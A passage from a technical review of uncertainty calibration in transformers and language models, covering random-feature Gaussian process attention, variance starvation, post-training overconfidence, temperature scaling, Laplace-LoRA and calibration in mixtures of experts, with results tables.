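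Mahfoozi and colleagues checked the token variances by adding noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a photograph of a bird. The variance rose mainly around the noisy patches, whether these were on the bird or in the background, and the predicted class stayed the same. The noisy patches should be easy to detect by comparing patches within the image, because they differ from the clean ones around them. Corruption of the whole image is harder to detect this way.

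### The correlated variant

A second version, RFF-CGP, applies the same approximation to the correlated attention of Bui and colleagues, which has separate query and key projections and a set of latent points between them. Computing the mean requires inverting two matrices, one for the keys and one for the latent points, and the Woodbury identity reduces both inversions to M × M. The amount of computation still grows in proportion to L.

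The variance covers only the step from the latent points to the queries and leaves out the uncertainty in predicting the latent values from the keys. In the earlier example with a latent point at 1, an exact kernel would give a variance of 0.63 for the latent-to-query step alone and 0.86 for both steps.

### Results on clean data

The experiments use three image datasets and three text datasets. The images are clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN). The text tasks are sorting newsgroup posts by topic (20 Newsgroups), detecting one-sided news articles (Hyperpartisan) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). All methods share a small transformer with five blocks, four heads and vectors of length 128, along with the same training schedule. The scores are averages over five runs. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

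| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 71.5% | 0.837 | 0.065 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.5% | 0.814 | 0.062 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.3% | 0.819 | 0.064 |
| SNGP | 72.7% | 0.807 | 0.063 |
| SGPA | 66.5% | 0.948 | 0.025 |
| RFF-CGP | 73.7% | 0.802 | 0.066 |
| RFF-GPA | 75.9% | 0.713 | 0.046 |

RFF-GPA had the highest accuracy and the best NLL. SGPA was better calibrated but made 39% more mistakes, and it was less accurate than in Chen and Li's own experiments. The correlated variant was more accurate than the standard transformer but no better calibrated.

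The 4.4-point gain over the standard transformer is larger than one would expect from a better estimate of uncertainty. Mahfoozi and colleagues avoided strong data augmentation so that it wouldn't confound the calibration results. Without it, random frequencies and noisy outputs may help by reducing overfitting, as augmentation would. If so, some of the gain could disappear in a model trained with augmentation.

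The ECEs on the other five datasets are closer together.

| Dataset | Standard | Temperature scaling | SGPA | RFF-GPA | RFF-CGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.137 |
| Hyperpartisan | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| SST-2 | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.101 |

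On Hyperpartisan, RFF-GPA was no better calibrated than the standard transformer, and on SST-2, Monte Carlo dropout did about as well (0.107). Mahfoozi and colleagues suggest that the correlated variant suits text because relations between words are asymmetric, but the evidence for this is thin. The two versions were almost equally accurate on SST-2 (79.0% and 78.9%), and on 20 Newsgroups the correlated variant had a worse NLL (1.64) than the standard transformer (1.48).

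Temperature scaling again did surprisingly little for the ECE, even on 20 Newsgroups, where it lowered the NLL from 1.48 to 1.22, the best of any method. An NLL improvement that large normally comes from removing overconfidence, which should lower the ECE too. The paper notes that temperature scaling can be combined with any of the methods, including RFF-GPA, but reports no such combination. It is therefore unknown how much of RFF-GPA's calibration advantage would remain after fitting a temperature to both models.

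### Results on corrupted images

The CIFAR-10 models were also tested on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, without retraining. The table gives the ECE at three severities and the accuracy at the highest severity.

| Method | ECE, severity 1 | ECE, severity 3 | ECE, severity 5 | Accuracy, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.079 | 0.131 | 0.209 | 50.3% |
| SNGP | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.207 | 50.8% |
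| SGPA | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.161 | 44.1% |
| RFF-CGP | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.197 | 49.0% |
| RFF-GPA | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 51.4% |

RFF-GPA had the lowest ECE at every corruption severity, tied with SGPA at the highest, and the best NLL throughout. Its accuracy lead over the standard transformer shrank from 4.4 points on clean images to 1.1 at severity 5.

If the calibration error on corrupted images is nearly all overconfidence, adding a model's ECE to its accuracy gives an estimate of its average confidence. Between severities 1 and 5, the standard transformer's estimated confidence fell by about 5 points while its accuracy fell by 18. RFF-GPA's estimated confidence fell by about 7.5 points while its accuracy fell by 19. RFF-GPA's confidence therefore responded somewhat more to corruption, but it still fell by much less than its accuracy.

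A higher temperature might produce the same difference, because confidence is more sensitive to the logits when it is further from 1. Neither these tests nor Chen and Li's included temperature scaling.

### Speed at different lengths

Mahfoozi and colleagues timed a single attention block with a small output layer on random numbers, using sequences of 64 to 4,096 tokens and a 24 GB graphics card. The time per training step grew linearly with sequence length for both random-feature methods and quadratically for standard attention and SNGP. The inducing-point methods became slow beyond about 500 tokens. The sparse method of Bui and colleagues ran out of memory above 512 tokens and SGPA above 1,024, so their published curves beyond those lengths are extrapolations.

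These timings support the claim about growth but don't measure the speed of a full model. They use 32 features per head, while the accuracy experiments use 64, and doubling the features quadruples the work in the LM² step. The paper describes prediction as a single forward pass, but its tests on corrupted images average ten samples per image. For a short sequence, ten passes through a random-feature model may well take longer than one pass through a standard transformer.

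None of the calibration tests uses more than about 512 tokens. For longer sequences, where the speed matters most, the paper gives timings but no evidence of how good the uncertainty estimates are.

### Variance starvation

The variance may be unreliable for long sequences. All the tokens' features lie in an M-dimensional space, and each key removes uncertainty in some direction of that space. When there are many more keys than features, the keys can cover every direction, so the variance can be low even for a query unlike any of the keys.

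Suppose the keys cover all the directions evenly. Each token's list of features has length 1, so ΦᵀΦ equals L/M times the identity matrix, and the variance of any query is

σ² / (L/M + σ²)

With 64 features, 256 tokens and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance is 0.1/4.1, or about 0.024, wherever the query is. An exact Gaussian process would give a variance of 1 to a query far from all the keys.

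| Tokens | Variance with 64 features | Variance with 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| 256 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 512 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 4,096 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 |

The worst case is when the features cover all directions evenly. If most of an image's patches are similar, their features cover only a few directions, and a query unlike them keeps most of its variance.

The comparison with 1 applies when a query can be far from all the keys. The shared projection in RFF-GPA rules this out, so the exact variance of a token unlike all the others is 0.091, which the features reduce to 0.024. This loss doesn't depend entirely on even coverage, because the variance averaged over a sequence's tokens can never exceed σ²M/L, which is 0.025 at 256 tokens and 0.0016 at 4,096. In the correlated variant, queries can lie far from the latent points, so the features could reduce the variance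 from 1.

The effect has been known for years in Bayesian optimisation, where a Gaussian process's variance guides the search for the best input to an unknown function. Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017) call it variance starvation in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*. When they fitted a one-dimensional function with 1,000 Fourier features, the confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations, worse with 1,000, and far too narrow with 5,000. The full Gaussian process handled the same 5,000 observations properly. They warn that the problem becomes serious once there are about as many observations as features. RFF-GPA is past that point on CIFAR-10, with four times as many patches as features per head.

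Random-feature predictions can deteriorate even with more features than observations. In *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020) saw this happen away from the data with 1,000 observations and 2,000 features. They attribute this to the use of Fourier waves, which extend over the whole input space and suit a process that behaves the same everywhere. Once the process is fitted to data, its uncertainty varies from place to place, which waves represent poorly. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the same failure with 500 features and describes the data as using up the features' degrees of freedom. In *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023), random features severely underestimated the uncertainty of a full Gaussian process with 5,000 observations.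 *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists the problem as a limitation.

An exact Gaussian process isn't always a reliable standard either. In *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, Karvonen and Oates (2026) show that the RBF kernel can be badly overconfident. They placed noise-free observations in one corner of a square, with a length scale of 2, and the variance was close to zero well outside that corner. This happens because the kernel is so smooth that a function's values in one small region determine it everywhere. They recommend less smooth Matérn kernels, under which the variance rose quickly away from the data. RFF-GPA draws its frequencies from a Gaussian, so its kernel always has the smoothness they warn against. A distribution with more high frequencies would avoid this, but it would not prevent starvation.

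Two features of RFF-GPA could weaken the effect. Training can raise σ², though this increases the variance of familiar and unfamiliar tokens alike. The method also draws new frequencies for each pass, which changes the mean. In the example with 256 tokens, if the values are independent with a variance of 1, this adds a variance of about 0.24 for a distant query, ten times the 0.024 from the formula. But this randomness comes from the poor approximation of the kernel. With even coverage, it affects familiar tokens about as much as unfamiliar ones, and it shrinks as sequences get longer.

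Mahfoozi and colleagues don't test for variance starvation. They never vary the number of features within an experiment or compare their variances with exact ones. The test with 12 noisy patches shows that the variance can still respond to a local change at 256 tokens, but it doesn't show whether the variance is the right size. The low ECEs on corrupted images don't show this either, because they may come from other effects of the random training.

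More features would help but require more computation. Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues prove in *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching* (2019) that the number of inducing points needed follows the effective dimension, roughly the number of distinct directions that the data occupy. If the same holds for features in attention, a long document that keeps introducing new material needs more features than a repetitive one. If M has to grow in proportion to L, the LM² computation becomes cubic in L again.

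Other remedies change the features or combine them with inducing points. Mutny and Krause (2018), in *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, choose the frequencies by numerical integration instead of at random. Calandriello and colleagues point out that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the input dimension, which makes it impractical for an attention head with 32 dimensions. Wilson and colleagues use random features only to draw a function from the prior, then correct it with kernel functions centred on the inducing points. In attention, a fixed number of inducing points would keep the computation proportional to the sequence length, and the variance would return to its prior level away from those points.

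Checking whether RFF-GPA needs such a remedy would take little compute. At 256 tokens, one can invert the full matrix and compare the exact variances with those from 32, 64 and 256 features, on clean and corrupted images.

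## Large language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, these probabilities work like a classifier's, and the confidence is the probability of the most probable letter. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Shakespeare" and "It was William Shakespeare". Long answers also have low probabilities because they contain many tokens. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.95, the whole text has a probability of 0.60.

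One way around this is to sample many answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws 50 answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Shakespeare, the confidence is 0.7. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, which it writes as ordinary text. A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another, so ECEs computed from different measures aren't directly comparable.

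### Size and post-training

During pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns them into assistants, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

Kadavath and colleagues tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, calibration improved with model size and improved further when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing that option.

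"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also describes training models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A 52-billion-parameter model trained this way on trivia separated the trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. When the task changed to guessing the last word of a passage, the AUROC fell to 0.606. It rose to 0.853 once the training data included that task and two others. Learned confidence, like a fitted temperature, can therefore fail under distribution shift.

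OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that post-training made GPT-4's calibration much worse on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Before post-training, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

Pretraining and reward-based training favour different probabilities. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70% chance that answer A is right and a 30% chance that B is. Pretraining minimises the NLL, which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If the model earns one point for each right answer, sampling A 70% of the time earns 0.58 points on average and always choosing A earns 0.70. Reward-based training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1.

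In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those below a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on example answers did little harm to calibration, but further training on preferred and rejected answers caused substantial miscalibration.

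These results differ from those of Kadavath and colleagues, who found that model size affected calibration. The difference may come from how the studies measured calibration, because small models may struggle with lettered options even if their sampled answers are well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain that pretrained models are well calibrated because a miscalibrated model could still reduce its loss by adjusting its confidence. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% reduces its average loss on them by 0.023. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone can reduce the loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds the adjustments that do reduce it.

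A model can make such an adjustment only if it can predict its own distribution of answers before it writes the first token. This is harder if it reasons step by step, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet produced. Pretrained models did become miscalibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned first, but they were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave other answers.

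### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models vary widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for a confidence between 0 and 100 with each answer. On 123 questions, GPT-5.6-sol's average stated confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find. In that harder condition, GPT-5.6-sol's lower confidences were informative but very rare. It gave a confidence below 90% for just five answers, of which one was right.

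*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures calibration on a proof task and reports ECEs of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. ECE is an average over confidence bins, and the error in the worst bin was much larger, at 0.5 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in each generation of a family had the better Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367, which was worse than the older 2.5 generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.121 with high effort. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures don't show that larger models are better calibrated. Strong models were underconfident on questions designed to be unanswerable. They gave the minimum confidence of 25% but guessed correctly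 far more often than that.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested whether a model's confidence predicts its success on research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach, and gave each a probability. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. The probabilities separated its successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.714, well above chance, even though the model had already discarded the conjectures it considered least promising.

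### Fitting a temperature

A single temperature can correct much of the miscalibration caused by post-training if the model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an RLHF model on three tests.

Temperature scaling divides logits, so it cannot be applied directly to confidence stated as a percentage. Replacing every 98% from GPT-5.6-sol with 82% would lower the ECE but would not identify the wrong answers. Even with logits, temperature scaling gives two questions the same confidence if their logits are the same.

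A temperature fitted on general text can also transfer badly. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, point out that only a few tokens in a typical response contain the actual answer or a fact. A temperature fitted on all the tokens mostly reflects the rest. Their method predicts a separate temperature for each token:

1. Run the language model and take its last hidden state at each position.
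2. Feed these states to one extra transformer layer, which outputs a temperature for each position.
3. Train only the extra layer, on a general set of instructions and answers.

The next table gives the ECE on three tests that were not used for fitting. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

| Model | Test | No correction | One temperature | Temperature per token |
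|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
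| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

The gains are large, but much of the improvement may come from the new training loss. Where the model's top token is wrong, this loss is lowest when every token in the vocabulary has equal probability. On MMLU with the smaller Llama model, the per-token method had an ECE of 0.125 with the new loss and 0.226 with the ordinary loss, compared with 0.270 for a single temperature. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature with the ordinary loss, so the table doesn't show how well a single temperature would do with the new loss.

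The new loss also has a weight that controls how strongly it penalises wrong tokens. Raising this weight from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 after finding that 0.6 did worse on TriviaQA, so the test sets had some influence on the method. A lower ECE didn't always mean better probabilities. For the 13-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, the per-token method had a Brier score of 0.200, the same as with no correction, while a single temperature lowered it to 0.185.

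*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, which works best when the two models' probabilities agree. Ideal temperatures for each token would have brought the probabilities much closer, but trained predictors did no better than one global temperature. Good per-token temperatures can therefore exist without being easy to predict, although this is only indirect evidence about calibration because the method aims for agreement between two models rather than accuracy.

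*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts one temperature for each task. A small network predicts a temperature from the features of each unlabelled question in a new task, and the method applies the average to all of them. If three questions give 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, all three get a temperature of 2.0. The network learns from many labelled tasks by minimising the NLL at the averaged temperatures, with mild regularisation towards temperatures near 1. Yu and colleagues use a similar method for images, but *Thermometer* trains in one stage and isn't limited to a linear prediction.

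Shen and colleagues found that language models were better calibrated with one temperature shared across a task than with a separate temperature for each question, probably because averaging removes errors in the individual predictions. The correction slows the model by only about 0.5%, and a network trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version. However, a new task has to resemble the training tasks. If a few labelled examples from the new setting are available, *BUDDY* uses them to adjust temperatures already fitted to groups of questions in a larger dataset.

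Training a model for calibration can improve it more than temperature scaling does. For Olmo2-7B, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that temperature scaling helped after preference training, but fine-tuning for calibration gave the lowest ECE. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, convert this into calibrated probabilities, and use reinforcement learning to train the model to state them. The researchers report better calibration than their baselines, including on unseen tasks. The trained model does not need repeated sampling when it answers.

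### A Gaussian around the adapter

None of these methods gives a model a distribution over its weights. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, add one to a pretrained model during fine-tuning. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a small update:

W = W₀ + BA

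A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain only 65,536 weights. The adapters used for Llama-2-7B in the experiments have about 6 million weights in total.

Laplace-LoRA then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adapters as usual. Call the resulting weights θ*.
2. Measure the curvature F of the loss around θ*, and combine it with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ. The fitted covariance of the weights is Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.
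3. Approximate each logit by a linear function of the weights, f(x) ≈ f*(x) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ*). Here f*(x) is the fine-tuned model's logit and g(x) is its gradient, which says how much the logit changes with each adapter weight.
4. For a new question, draw logits from the resulting Gaussian, apply the softmax to each draw and average the probabilities.

The linear approximation makes the last step much simpler, because a linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian. The logit for one option has mean f*(x) and variance g(x)ᵀΣg(x). The sampling also accounts for the covariances between the options' logits.

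The full matrix Σ would have about 3.6 × 10¹³ entries. Yang and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and represent its curvature by two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its gradients. Even one of these smaller matrices can be as large as the original weight matrix, in which case the method stores it in low-rank form. A less computationally demanding version that ignored correlations between weights didn't improve calibration consistently.

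### A kernel made of gradients

The linearised model is a Gaussian process. At any finite set of questions, the logits are fixed numbers plus weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so they have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the weight changes θ − θ* start with variance 1/λ and no correlations, the covariance between the logits at two questions is

k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′)/λ

Two questions are similar under this kernel if the same changes to the adapter would move their logits in the same direction.

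The usual Gaussian process formula also follows. Take a two-option task with a single logit, and let the rows of G be the gradients at the training questions. With p as the model's probability for one of the options, each question adds p(1 − p)ggᵀ to the curvature. If W is the diagonal matrix of these factors p(1 − p), the Woodbury identity gives

gᵀ(λI + GᵀWG)⁻¹g = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + W⁻¹)⁻¹k

The right-hand side is the exact variance formula from the background section, with 1/(p(1 − p)) in place of the noise variance. SNGP does something very similar with 1,024 random cosines in place of the gradients. Laplace-LoRA has no inducing points, so it isn't a sparse Gaussian process. Its mean is the fine-tuned model's prediction.

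Suppose an adapter has two weights, λ is 1, and ten training questions all have gradient (2, 0) and probability 0.5. Together they add 10 × 0.25 × 4 = 10 to the curvature in the first direction and nothing in the second. The next table shows three new questions, each with a logit of 2. The last column uses SNGP's approximate adjustment, although Yang and colleagues found that random samples work considerably better on real models.

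| Gradient of the new question | Variance before training | Variance after training | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4.00 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| (0, 2) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.78 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Without variance, the confidence would be 0.88. The first question resembles the training data, so its confidence stays just below 0.88. The second depends on a weight that the training data didn't constrain, so its confidence falls further.

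The third question is as unfamiliar as the second by this measure, but its variance is tiny because the adapter barely affects its logit. If the frozen pretrained model is confidently wrong on such a question, Laplace-LoRA will hardly correct it, because the method represents uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning and treats everything from pretraining as certain.

### Laplace-LoRA against a temperature

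Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of questions. In WinoGrande, the model picks which of two nouns a sentence refers to. ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ yes-or-no questions. In the main comparison with temperature scaling, they held back 20% of the training data to set either the temperature or λ. ECEs are in percent.

| Questions | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, no correction | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
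|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA had better NLL than temperature scaling on all six sets and better ECE on five, but the margins were small. On the first three sets, temperature scaling alone achieved at least 95% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in NLL. Neither method did well on the small WinoGrande set. The model was right 67% of the time, so giving its preferred option a probability of 0.67 on every question would have produced an NLL of about 0.63, better than both methods.

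Laplace-LoRA has a clearer advantage when there is no held-out data. It can set λ from the training data alone, using an estimate of the marginal likelihood. On the small WinoGrande set, this cut the ECE from 31.2% to 2.1% and the NLL from 3.15 to 0.60. An ensemble of three fine-tuned models had an ECE of 24.7%. Temperature scaling isn't possible in this setting, because a temperature chosen on examples the model has already fitted would be far too low.

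### New subjects

Yang and colleagues also tested the model they had fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with questions from ARC, a mild distribution shift, and from four MMLU subjects, a larger shift. These models used no held-out data.

| Questions | Accuracy, Laplace-LoRA | ECE, no correction | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, no correction | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 78.9% | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
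| ARC-Challenge | 69.2% | 22.2 | 8.8 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| ARC-Easy | 78.5% | 15.8 | 6.2 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Computer science | 45.1% | 34.2 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Engineering | 39.1% | 38.4 | 25.5 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Law | 37.3% | 35.2 | 24.7 | 2.12 | 1.74 |
| Health | 49.1% | 34.2 | 17.9 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Laplace-LoRA lowered both scores everywhere, but the model remained badly overconfident on the larger shift. Assigning equal probability to all four options gives an NLL of 1.39, which is better than Laplace-LoRA's NLL in engineering, law and health.

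If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, the uncorrected model's average confidence fell by about 12 points between OpenBookQA and health, and Laplace-LoRA's fell by about 18, while accuracy fell by 30. Between OpenBookQA and law, confidence fell by about 22 points without correction and 23 with Laplace-LoRA, while accuracy fell by more than 40. So the added variance lowered confidence only modestly more on the new subjects than on OpenBookQA, and much of the improvement came from lower confidence on all questions.

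These results don't include temperature scaling. Yang and colleagues also tested the models they had tuned on held-out data, and report that Laplace-LoRA typically improved on the other methods in that test.

### Cost and later methods

Measuring the curvature adds little to the time and memory needed for fine-tuning. Ten measurements during training increased running time by 2% to 14% and memory use by 1% to 5%, and one measurement would be enough. These timings exclude prediction, which needs the gradient of every option's logit for each new question.

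Later methods fit the Gaussian differently. *BLoB* (2024) learns the mean and variance of the adapter weights together during fine-tuning, so the uncertainty can influence what the adapter learns. It makes only A random, so with a rank of 8, the random part of each layer's output can vary in at most eight directions. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) puts a similar low-rank Gaussian around an already trained adapter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing such methods on models that handle images as well as text.

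### Why Gaussian process layers have stayed small

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Laplace-LoRA restricted to the adapter on the output layer, which is close to a Gaussian process on the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. With held-out data, it did about as well as the full method and had a lower ECE on three of the six question sets. Without held-out data, it made almost no difference on three sets. On the medium WinoGrande set, for example, its ECE was 22.6%, compared with 23.0% without correction and 7.4% for the full method.

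Tran and colleagues scaled SNGP-style last-layer Gaussian processes to T5 and image models with up to about a billion parameters. A more recent paper, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), applies Gaussian processes to the meanings of answers from vision-language models.

An SNGP layer that covers a language model's whole vocabulary would be very large. With 1,024 features and a separate covariance matrix for each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, it would need about 34 billion numbers, nearly five times the number of weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. Sharing one matrix across tokens or restricting the layer to a few answer options would avoid this.

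No published language model with billions of parameters appears to use Gaussian process attention. The small transformers of Mahfoozi and colleagues have about a million weights, excluding embeddings and assuming the usual proportions. Besides the method's incompatibility with pretrained attention weights, several obstacles stand in the way of scaling it up.

Generating text requires each token to attend only to the tokens before it. In random-feature attention, the matrix to invert depends on which keys are present, so every position needs its own inverse. A classifier needs one 64 × 64 inverse per head for a whole sequence, but a language model training on 4,096 tokens would need 4,096 per head. Updating the inverse as each key arrives keeps the total work proportional to the sequence length. However, the updates must happen in order, which gives up the parallel processing that makes transformers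 quick to train.

Sampling inside the attention blocks multiplies the computation needed for every generated token. Each sample also needs its own stored keys and values, because the noise in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

Yang and colleagues compare the number of uncertain quantities in the two approaches. For 1,000 sequences of 30 tokens, Llama-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, produces about a billion attention weights in total, compared with 6 million adapter weights. They also doubt that Bayesian pretraining is worth the computation, since large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated. The results of Nakkiran and colleagues support this, at least for direct answers. Most of the miscalibration seems to arise after pretraining, when representing uncertainty in adapters takes much less computation.

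### Mixtures of experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router chooses or weights several sub-networks for each input. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to one linear layer in each expert after fine-tuning. However, *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mixture can be unreliable even when its experts are reliable.

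With hard routing, each input goes to one expert. If every expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives, the whole model is also calibrated, and it stays calibrated if only the share of inputs sent to each expert changes. With soft routing, the model averages the experts' probabilities, and this guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose two experts estimate the probability that a comment is toxic, the router weights them equally, and these four cases are equally common:

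| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Each expert is perfectly calibrated. For instance, when Expert 1 estimates 0.6, the true frequency is 0.5 in half of the cases and 0.7 in the other half. But the average of the experts' estimates is wrong whenever they agree.

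A soft mixture can also be calibrated overall because the errors of its different combinations of experts and weights cancel. Suppose two combinations both give 0.7, and the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.6. If the combinations are equally common, the mixture is calibrated at 0.7. If the second becomes three times as common as the first, the true frequency drops to 0.65, even though the experts haven't changed. Wong and colleagues prove that a mixture stays calibrated under every such change in proportions only if each combination is calibrated separately. A temperature can't fix this, for the same reason that it can't separate two images with the same logits.

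Their remedy weights training examples in proportion to exp(η × loss), so examples with a higher loss count more. With η = 1, two examples with losses of 0.1 and 2.1 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. They tested it with mixtures of four experts on top of a small image or text network, using CIFAR-10H, which includes ambiguous images on which people disagree, and CivilComments, which includes comments that mention demographic groups.

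| Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images | Single network | 64.8% | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Ambiguous images | Ordinary mixture | 63.7% | 0.281 | 0.262 |
| Ambiguous images | Experts calibrated separately | 63.7% | 0.262 | 0.241 |
| Ambiguous images | Reweighted training | 61.2% | 0.074 | 0.115 |
| Comments on groups | Single network | 86.7% | 0.105 | 0.097 |
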